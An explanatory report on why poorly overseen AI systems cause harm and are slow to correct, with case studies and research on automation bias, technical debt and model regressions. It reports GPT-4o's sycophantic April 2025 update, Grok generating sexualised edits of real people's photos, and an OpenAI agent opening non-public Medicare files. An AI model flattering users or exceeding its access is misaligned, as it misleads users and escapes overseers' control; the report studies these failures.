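# AI systems without adequate oversight: the harm they cause and why it can block their correction

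## What is oversight of an AI system, and what does it take to correct one?

Oversight of an AI system means that people observe what it does and have the knowledge and authority to have it changed or stopped. Organisations use AI systems to read medical scans, rank job applicants, answer customers and write software, and these systems make mistakes that their builders did not foresee. Some mistakes appear on the first day, and others appear months later because the system's users or the world around it have changed since its training. To correct a mistake, somebody has to notice it, find its cause and get a repair into every place where the system runs. If nobody is in a position to notice the mistake, the system keeps repeating it, quickly and on a large scale.

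The worry about poorly overseen AI systems involves two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that poor oversight allows more harm. The second, less obvious claim is that this harm, or the dependence people develop on the system in the meantime, slows the eventual correction.

### Who can see a fault, and who can repair it

The developer is the organisation that builds a model or an AI system and can change it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on its own tasks, customers or citizens. A hospital that buys a tool for finding bleeding in head scans is a deployer, and the company that trained the tool is its developer. European law uses the word "provider" for roughly the developer's role. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the provider as remaining responsible for a system's design and updates from first deployment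 until decommissioning, while the deployer routinely sets up, uses and inspects the system within that longer period.

A downstream user is a person or firm whose work or product depends on a model that someone else controls. One firm can hold several roles at once. For example, a company that builds a report-writing assistant on another company's language model and sells it to hospitals is the developer of the assistant and a downstream user of the model.

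This division of labour matters for correction because one organisation often knows about a fault that only another can repair. The hospital's radiologists see the missed bleeds, but only the company can retrain the tool.

### What makes oversight adequate

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when something in them calls for action. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the job, train the person who gets it and give that person time to do it, even where people already work alongside the system.

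*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. The first is causal power, meaning that some action available to the overseer would reduce the risk. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with a stop button that does not work. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that scores university applications it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a score and report the problem to the provider. The second condition is epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would help. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. The paper gives the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that an ordinary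 person's mind wanders. Last, the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed may meet the other three conditions and still let errors pass.

Adequate oversight requires information, competence, authority and time to act. If any one of these is missing, the others lose most of their value. Gaube and colleagues warn in particular against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, because to outsiders this looks like control.

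The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to uses it classes as high-risk. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires that a person be able to understand the output, override it and stop the system, not that a person be present, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign this job to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 (from August 2026) for one group of high-risk systems and to August 2028 for another.

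Oversight also varies in how close it is to the individual decision, and Gaube and colleagues separate three layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient works in real time. A system designer who monitors performance across many cases, and retrains the tool when it drifts, works on the system as a whole. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining enforces rules and contracts. Correcting an output is easy to confuse with correcting the system. A radiologist can fix every bad report she sees, but the tool will remain just as faulty for the next patient unless somebody collects her corrections and passes them to the developer.

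### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "oversight" more narrowly, separating it from control. Control is what people do before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of management and policy, and consists of detecting failures, remedying them and giving people incentives to prevent more. A developer's standing instructions to a chatbot are therefore a control, as is training that makes it less likely to produce harmful answers. Auditing logs, hearing appeals against automated decisions and reporting accidents are oversight. So is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system before its release, because it finds problems but relies on controls to fix them.

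Distinguishing control from oversight is useful because they fail in different ways. A control can only enforce limits that somebody defined beforehand or that a person can judge on the spot. Oversight can catch failures nobody anticipated, but only if they are visible to the people looking, and Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as a condition for all oversight. Even good detection may come too late. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment the next day can often reverse it, but many other harms can't be undone.

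Oversight can also lapse without any change to the software. For example, a self-driving car's safety plan might assume that a passenger could take the wheel in heavy rain. If the operator starts using the cars to carry children, the plan no longer works, even though the cars haven't changed.

Like the AI Act, Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" to mean both monitoring an AI system and intervening in it. This broader definition suits the question of how quickly a fault is repaired, because repair requires both.

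### The kinds of update

An update is any change to a system in use. Updates differ in how much of the system they alter.

The lightest correction is to change the model's instructions. Many AI products built on language models contain hidden instructions for how the model should behave, which a developer can rewrite without changing the model itself. The next lightest is to add a filter, a separate program that screens what goes into the model or what comes out. A filter can block a harmful answer quickly, but the model still tends to produce it. A heavier correction is to retrain the model, which changes its weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Retraining can correct the fault itself, though it may also alter behaviour that nobody meant to alter. Replacing the whole model with another is heavier still.

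A developer can also roll a system back to an earlier version, or withdraw the system or model from use entirely. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacked the fault, and it discards the developer's later repairs. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that a careless shutdown could badly disrupt the users, clients and services that depend on a model. They add that any correction that modifies the model is in tension with keeping it stable for people who build on it or want to reproduce research done with it. Developers can also take intermediate measures, such as limiting who may use a model and for what.

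A correction that changes more of what users see can be faster to make than one that changes less. A developer who has kept the previous version may be able to roll back to it in minutes, while a retraining run with a smaller visible effect takes weeks.

When deciding whether to delay an update, its purpose matters more than its size. A corrective update removes a fault or reduces a harm, while a capability update lets the system do something new. Delaying a corrective update leaves people exposed to a known harm, whereas delaying a capability update may prevent harms that nobody has yet looked for. Retraining can serve either purpose, and developers often combine the two, so a new model version may repair an old fault while adding abilities that need fresh testing. Whether such updates should go faster or slower is then two questions, and the sensible answer may be to release the repair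 now and test the new abilities for longer.

### From fault to repair

In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses an AI system to decide claims. After the claim form changes, the system begins to reject valid claims from people with two addresses. Correcting the system takes eight steps.

1. Detect: somebody notices that valid claims are failing.
2. Diagnose: staff trace the rejections to the new form, which may require the insurer's records and the developer's knowledge of the model together.
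3. Decide: a person with authority chooses to act, picks the kind of update, and settles whether the system keeps running in the meantime.
4. Build: engineers make the change.
5. Test: they check that the fault has gone and that nothing which used to work has broken.
6. Approve: a manager, a client or in some fields a regulator signs off.
7. Release: the update reaches every copy in use.
8. Verify: somebody confirms, on real claims, that the repair works.

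Correction time is the total time these steps take. It runs from when the fault begins, well before anybody knows about it, until the repair is working everywhere. Steps can repeat, because the engineers go back to building after a failed test and may go back to diagnosis after a failed verification.

If a system makes *n* decisions a day and a share *p* of them is wrong, it makes *n* × *p* × *T* wrong decisions over a correction time of *T* days. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the insurer's system decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or 200 a day. If detection takes 30 days and the remaining steps take 10, the system makes 200 × 40 = 8,000 wrong decisions. If detection takes 3 days and the remaining steps still take 10, the total falls to 200 × 13 = 2,600.

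Faster repair would have achieved much less. If the repair took 5 days instead of 10 and detection still took 30, the system would make 7,000 wrong decisions. Stopping the system on the day of detection and handing the claims to human staff would leave 6,000 in the slow case and 600 in the fast one, plus any errors and delays the staff add. These figures assume that the error rate stays constant and that every wrong decision matters equally, and they ignore the possibility of reversing some of them.

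Given this arithmetic, earlier detection certainly reduces the total harm, but whether a given overseer detects errors earlier is an empirical question. The claim that poor oversight lets more harm through is therefore not quite true by definition. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which human overseers failed to spot wrong outputs, and others in which the overseers introduced errors and biases of their own. A 2% error rate is also hard for an overseer to notice, because 98 of every 100 cases look fine.

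The example assumes that the repair takes 10 days whether the fault has run for 3 days or 30, so it doesn't account for the claim that harm or dependence slows correction. Suppose instead that every three days the fault runs undetected add one day to the repair, because there are more damaged records to sort out and more people have arranged their work around the system. A fault detected after 30 days would then take 20 days to repair and lead to 10,000 wrong decisions, compared with 2,800 if it were detected after 3 days. The rate of one day in three is invented. Whether the true rate is large, small or zero is a harder question, and one that predates modern AI.

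### The Collingridge dilemma

To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that the harm exists or is coming, and they must be able to change the technology. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) explains the argument and quotes this passage in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*.

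His example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time people could see these effects, change had become hard. He attributed this to entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first one, so that changing it means changing them too.

Because Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little damage before they undo it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress that his remedies went beyond watching for errors. He also wanted people to keep several technical options open, manage entrenchment as it grew, and choose technologies whose performance suffers less when something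 goes wrong.

Croy raises the good objection that making a technology easy to correct costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. That requires estimating how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge had ruled out. Croy gets round this by arguing that people are not usually so ignorant of a technology's effects. Nobody could predict the effects of the car in 1908, but people in 1990 could say a good deal about those of the electric car.

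AI systems now in use seem more like the electric car. Developers and deployers have seen earlier systems fail, so they can often guess what kind of fault to look for, even if they can't guess where it will appear. The part of the dilemma about the difficulty of change fits AI less well. A developer can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, whereas a car is a physical machine with roads and refineries built around it. If AI systems do get slower to correct as they age, much of the delay probably comes from what has accumulated around the code, such as the records the system has altered, the people who rely on it, the approvals it needs and the copies that other people hold.

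## What goes wrong when nobody is properly watching, and why is it noticed late?

A repair can't start until somebody with the authority to order it accepts that something is wrong. In the five cases below, that took from a few days to several years. The faults have little in common technically, but in each case there was a delay between the first sign of trouble and the decision to act. The delay was not always caused by people failing to notice the problem.

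### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients who had earned more than they declared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the recipient had to show that the declaration was right or repay part of the benefit.

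Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job, lived on benefits and truthfully declared no income for the second half. The software spread the $26,000 evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, so each of those declarations looked false.

Robodebt used simple automation, not machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, which described it as a rigid system of business rules. The case is therefore not evidence about faults hidden in a trained model's weights. Anyone who read Robodebt's central rule could see what was wrong with it, yet the scheme ran for more than four years.

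The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began, when the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging did not comply with the legislation, as LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful* recounts. Human Services, the separate department building the scheme, had its own evidence. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually. In a 2015 pilot of 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond. At full scale, the software would have used averages for people who did not respond.

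Human Services went ahead on 1 July 2015, with staff doing much of the work by hand, and moved the process online a year later. In early 2016 a compliance officer told her supervisors that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. By December the criticism was public, and in March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it provided too little evidence of a debt. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the practice broke social security law.

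The government then repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion, according to the commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them.

Many people knew, so it is hard to blame the delay on ignorance. What they knew either did not reach those who could stop the scheme or reached them in a form they could ignore. Officials removed the references to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet. A draft brief on the pilot never went to the head of Human Services. The department later commissioned a report from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers and, when it turned out critical, never took delivery of it.

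Outside inspection made things worse. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. The department first withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it with the false explanation that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments kept citing that report to defend the scheme. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading Social Services staff who were preparing the Cabinet submission. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

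The lawyers could see the problem but had no power to correct it, which Sterz and colleagues would call epistemic access without causal power. The Ombudsman could investigate but relied on the departments for the facts.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had tested the model itself but published little about how well it worked.

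In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It also flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843, about 12%, involved sepsis, so a doctor would have had to look into roughly eight flagged stays to find one real case.

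The study also measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic's own material reported 76% to 83%, while the Michigan researchers found 63%.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as it expected customers to do. That objection is fair for the threshold but weaker for the ranking, which does not depend on where a hospital sets its alerts. In October 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

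Nobody knows how many patients the faulty version harmed. Doctors also look for sepsis without the software, so they may have diagnosed some of the patients it missed. The fault stayed hidden because detecting it required a study, which a hospital had to pay for itself to learn what its supplier might have told it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

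The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. None of the tests that could delay a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

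By Sunday 27 April, users' feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so the update could have reached a very large number of people, but OpenAI did not count how many of them were harmed.

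This is the best-handled of the five cases. OpenAI had kept the earlier version, controlled every copy in ChatGPT and was looking at feedback from the first day. The update was also only days old, so OpenAI could roll it back before people had grown attached to it. By contrast, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself in August 2025, the opposition was so strong that it restored the model (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

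### Grok's image edits

People can use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, inside the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate depends on how the group defined "sexualised".

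The images were easy to detect because they were appearing in public feeds and the people in them were complaining. By 2 January 2026, Reuters had reported on the large number of images, and Grok's account had acknowledged lapses in its safeguards. On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such images, but subscribers still could. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

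xAI's second restriction worked in part. Reuters reporters tested it later in January by giving Grok photographs of themselves and saying that the person shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. The flood of such images posted publicly on X had subsided by then, but the chatbot still made them in private.

Three governments blocked Grok without waiting for the repair: Indonesia on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. All three had restored access by early February after being promised better safeguards. A national block can quickly put pressure on a company, but it also cuts off every harmless use and doesn't protect anyone from images made in other countries.

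### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The government therefore went 84 days without hearing from OpenAI that an outside system had opened its files. OpenAI itself did not know for at least the first 44 of those days. After finding out in August, it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on the exact date of discovery. Better monitoring could shorten the time before discovery but not the delay afterwards, which incident-reporting laws address.

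### How long the gaps were

| Case | Fault in use | First warning | Stop, repair or disclosure | From use to that point | From warning to that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 1 July 2015 | November 2014, legal advice | November 2019, averaging alone no longer used | 52 months | 60 months |
| Epic sepsis model | By December 2018, start of the Michigan data | June 2021, independent study | October 2022, overhaul reported | About 46 months | About 15 months |
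| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Before release, testers' doubts | 29 April 2025, rollback complete | 5 days | More than 5 days |
| Grok image edits | By 29 December 2025, start of the count | By 2 January 2026, public reports | 14 January 2026, partial restriction | 16 days | 12 days |
| Medicare files | 18 June 2026 | August 2026, OpenAI learns | 10 September 2026, government told | 84 days | 10 to 40 days |

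Lawyers noticed the fault in Robodebt, and testers the one in the GPT-4o update, before either reached the public. More monitoring after release would have added little to what they already knew. The Epic model is the clearest case of late detection, because the study was published about 30 months after the Michigan data began. With Grok, nearly all the delay came from deciding what to do.

Even a short gap can do a lot of damage. Grok's lasted about a hundredth as long as Robodebt's, but Grok produced sexualised images at an estimated rate of more than 270,000 a day.

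These cases can't show how common such failures are, because they are all failures that made the news. Faults that a deployer notices and repairs within hours seldom do. Faults that nobody has discovered are also missing, and the time they go unnoticed is still growing. The table may therefore make typical delays look longer or shorter than they are, but it can still show where delays arise when things go badly.

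### Uses that nobody has registered

An organisation can't oversee a system it doesn't know it is using. Employees often use public chatbots without asking their employer, a practice called shadow AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's rules, such as uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. About 57% said they had hidden their use and presented AI-written work as their own, and 66% had relied on its output without checking it.

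The university carried out the survey with KPMG, which sells advice on managing AI and so has some interest in alarming results. People also tend to under-report breaking rules, which would make the figures too low. Even if the true share were half as large, many employers would have no complete list of the AI systems that affect their work. If a chatbot began giving bad answers on a point of tax law, those employers would not know which staff to warn or which finished documents to check.

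### Decisions without records

Registered systems can also be hard to inspect. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens when an organisation replaces front-line staff with software. An auditor could ask an employee why she had refused a loan, but software may keep no record of why a loan was refused. If the software learned its rules from data, managers may be unable to read those rules.

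When the organisation loses the employee, it also loses her discretion. A clerk who sees an absurd result can stop and phone the customer. Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked through a recipient's file and could ask employers for information. Under the scheme, according to a whistleblower's account reproduced by Self Employed Australia, officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already provided. The scheme had removed a control that nobody had recognised as one, because it was staff doing their jobs with ordinary care.

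Investigators need records of what officials were told as well as logs of the software. Officials from the two Australian departments discussed averaging in October 2014 at informal meetings with no agenda and no minutes. A perfect technical log would have shown which debts the software calculated, but not who had been told that the calculation was unlawful.

### Success measures that reward the fault

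Managers usually watch a few numbers, and sometimes a fault improves them. Human Services judged Robodebt by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and a false debt counted towards both. The worse the software was at telling real overpayments from false ones, the more successful the scheme appeared. Throughout 2016 the minister received reports of unprecedented results, with no mention of the staff's concerns.

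Something similar happened at OpenAI when its April update added a training reward based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which pushed the model towards answers people liked. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It then evaluated the update partly through an A/B test of whether users liked it. People often enjoy flattery, so this test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, and a larger one would probably have produced the same wrong result with more statistical confidence.

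The sepsis model is a subtler case. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), studied about 77,000 hospital patients in Michigan. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of the model's apparent skill came from records of what doctors already suspected, so a hospital that looked only at the 87% figure would have wrongly believed it had an early warning system.

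The remedy is to choose at least one measure that gets worse when the fault gets worse. For Robodebt, this could have been the share of debts that were confirmed when an officer recalculated them from payslips. Human Services had made a roughly similar comparison in 2014, before the launch, which produced the 95% figure.

### People who cannot complain

The people a system harms are often the first to know, if they know at all. Robodebt's letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so recipients could not judge whether it was wrong or easily challenge it (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2023). Some were asked about earnings from five years earlier, for which they had had no reason to keep payslips. Failing to answer counted against them, because the software then used their average earnings.

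A successful complaint can still fail to correct the system. The department did not appeal the tribunal's ruling of March 2017, and a senior official later accepted that this was an admission that the ruling was correct. Yet the department kept applying averaging to other people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions struck down the practice while the scheme continued. Like the radiologist's corrections to single reports, each ruling fixed one case, and effectively nobody had the job of working out what the rulings meant for everyone else.

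The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route for people to seek review of automated decisions, publication of the rules so that outside experts could examine them, and a body to audit such systems. However, a review route does little for people who don't know that a system affected them, such as a patient scored by a sepsis model or someone whose Medicare file was opened by an agent. In such cases, only the developer, the deployer or an auditor can notice a problem.

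### Reviewers who approve by default

Governments often respond to these problems by requiring a person to review automated decisions. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they fail in two ways. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as recognising which recommendations are wrong. Second, the reviewer's presence makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it and later blame the reviewer. Green proposes that agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the task and that experiments support the kind of review they plan.

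Robodebt fits the second criticism rather well. In 2017 the responsible minister added a manual step before debts were calculated by averaging. A person now took part, but the rule was still unlawful, so even a careful official applying it would have produced unlawful debts.

Recent experiments support the first criticism. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were volunteers judging invented candidates. Real recruiters may resist biased advice more, because they have to work with the people they hire.

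Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output. One group could consult correct advice from a language model, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The sample is small, and the researchers planted far more errors than a good model would make, though rare errors are also harder to spot.

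Zöller and colleagues, in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, largely because doctors and models made different mistakes. When the models missed the right diagnosis, a doctor often gave it.

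The doctors in that study had reached their diagnoses without seeing what the models suggested, which may explain much of the difference. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first can easily adopt its mistake, and then the second opinion adds nothing. Asking for the human judgement first takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case, and deployers often buy these systems to save that time. A quicker compromise is for staff to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the output and compare the answers afterwards. This would not catch every wrong decision, but it could show a deployer that the system had started going wrong, provided that somebody with authority reads the comparison. OpenAI's testers had formed their own view of the April update by using it, and they were right to be uneasy, but the company gave more weight to thumbs-up ratings from users.

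## Why can repairing one fault in an AI system cause another?

Engineers repairing a faulty AI system have to change it without breaking the parts that work. In ordinary software they can often find the lines responsible. Robodebt's averaging rule, for example, was one step in a program, and a programmer could have deleted it. A learned model has no such step to delete, because its behaviour comes from weights that training adjusted together, and the same weights contribute to many different answers.

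Suppose the insurer's system from the earlier example is a simple learned model that gives each claim points and rejects any claim that reaches 5. Training gave it values of 3 points for two addresses, 2 for a new policy and 2 for a missing receipt. An honest customer with two addresses and a new policy scores 5, so the system rejects her claim. The engineers retrain the model, the points for two addresses fall to 1, and her claim passes with 3. However, a fraudulent claim with two addresses and a missing receipt also used to score 5, and now it passes with 3 too. The repair caused a new fault because both decisions depended on the points for two addresses.

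A large language model has billions of such numbers, and nobody can read off what most of them do, so engineers find many side effects only by testing. Rewriting the model's instructions doesn't change the weights, but it can also cause side effects. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that small changes in wording can alter the format of a model's output and break the software that reads it.

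### Technical debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt for the extra work that building software quickly creates later. A team that skips tests or documentation saves time at first but loses it whenever it has to change the program. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied the idea to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argued that learned systems are fairly quick to build but expensive to maintain, because they have the usual problems of software and several of their own.

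One reason is entanglement. If engineers change a single input to a model, the importance of every other input may shift. Changes to the training data or settings may have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Correction cascades arise when a team adapts an existing model by building a second one on top of it. Suppose a model overestimates repair costs by $100, and another team, which needs accurate figures quickly, trains a small model that learns to subtract $100. If the first team later repairs the original model, the second team's estimates become $100 too low. When several corrections are stacked, improving any one model can make the whole system worse, which discourages teams from improving any of them.

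Models also acquire undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without its developer knowing. An engineer may find a file of risk scores on a shared server and build a product that relies on it. If the model's developer later improves the scores, the change may break that product. The developer can't test for this or warn the engineer, because it doesn't know the product exists.

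Poor oversight makes all three problems worse. If nobody recorded which data and settings produced the current version, engineers cannot easily tell which change caused a new fault. Staff with nobody to report a fault to may write their own correction and then leave the organisation. Employees who hide their use of a chatbot become undeclared consumers within their own firm. Forgotten code can be dangerous in ordinary software too. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

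This is a plausible technical reason to expect neglected systems to take longer to repair. But Sculley and colleagues argue from experience and examples, not measured repair times, so we can't estimate the delay from their account.

### Negative flips

A regression is something that an earlier version did correctly and a newer version does wrongly. Researchers call a single case of this a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the fraction of all cases that are negative flips.

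Suppose an update raises a system's accuracy on 1,000 cases from 90% to 92%. It fixes 50 errors and introduces 30.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. Of the 80 remaining errors, 30 are new to users. Users may know to double-check the other 50, but they have no reason to suspect the new ones.

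Accuracy alone can't show this, because the change in accuracy depends only on the difference between errors fixed and errors added. An update that fixed 20 errors and added none would also reach 92%. So would one that replaced all 100 old errors with 80 new ones.

The rate counts all errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. If the 50 repaired errors were missed cancers and the 30 new ones were misspelt names, the hospital should install the update.

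### A more accurate system can make a worse team

People who work with an AI system learn where it tends to fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts its predictions for them, and some get the wrong care.

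The researchers tested this idea with a game in which online workers decided whether boxes were defective. An AI called Marvin advised them and was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead pay for a perfect answer, which left them with no gain or loss. Accepting every answer earned nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 equals 0.2 × 16. To make money, workers had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

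After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now made errors on only some of the boxes it had previously got wrong, such as small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, the updated Marvin made errors on boxes where they had learned to trust it. These workers did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, although their performance stabilized again as they learned the new pattern of errors.

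The game probably exaggerates the danger for experts. Its designers made sure no worker could judge a box by looking at it, but a doctor can examine the patient and may notice that the advice is odd.

Bansal and colleagues also trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second versions ranked cases better in every test, but they were correct on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first versions had got right. This was an unusually drastic update, since few developers would release a model trained on 200 examples, but it shows that ordinary training does nothing specific to keep a new version correct on cases the earlier version got right.

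### Regressions between language models

Newer research finds the same mixture of gains and losses in language models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions covering specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction following. A language model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so they asked each model every question 50 times. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

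| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
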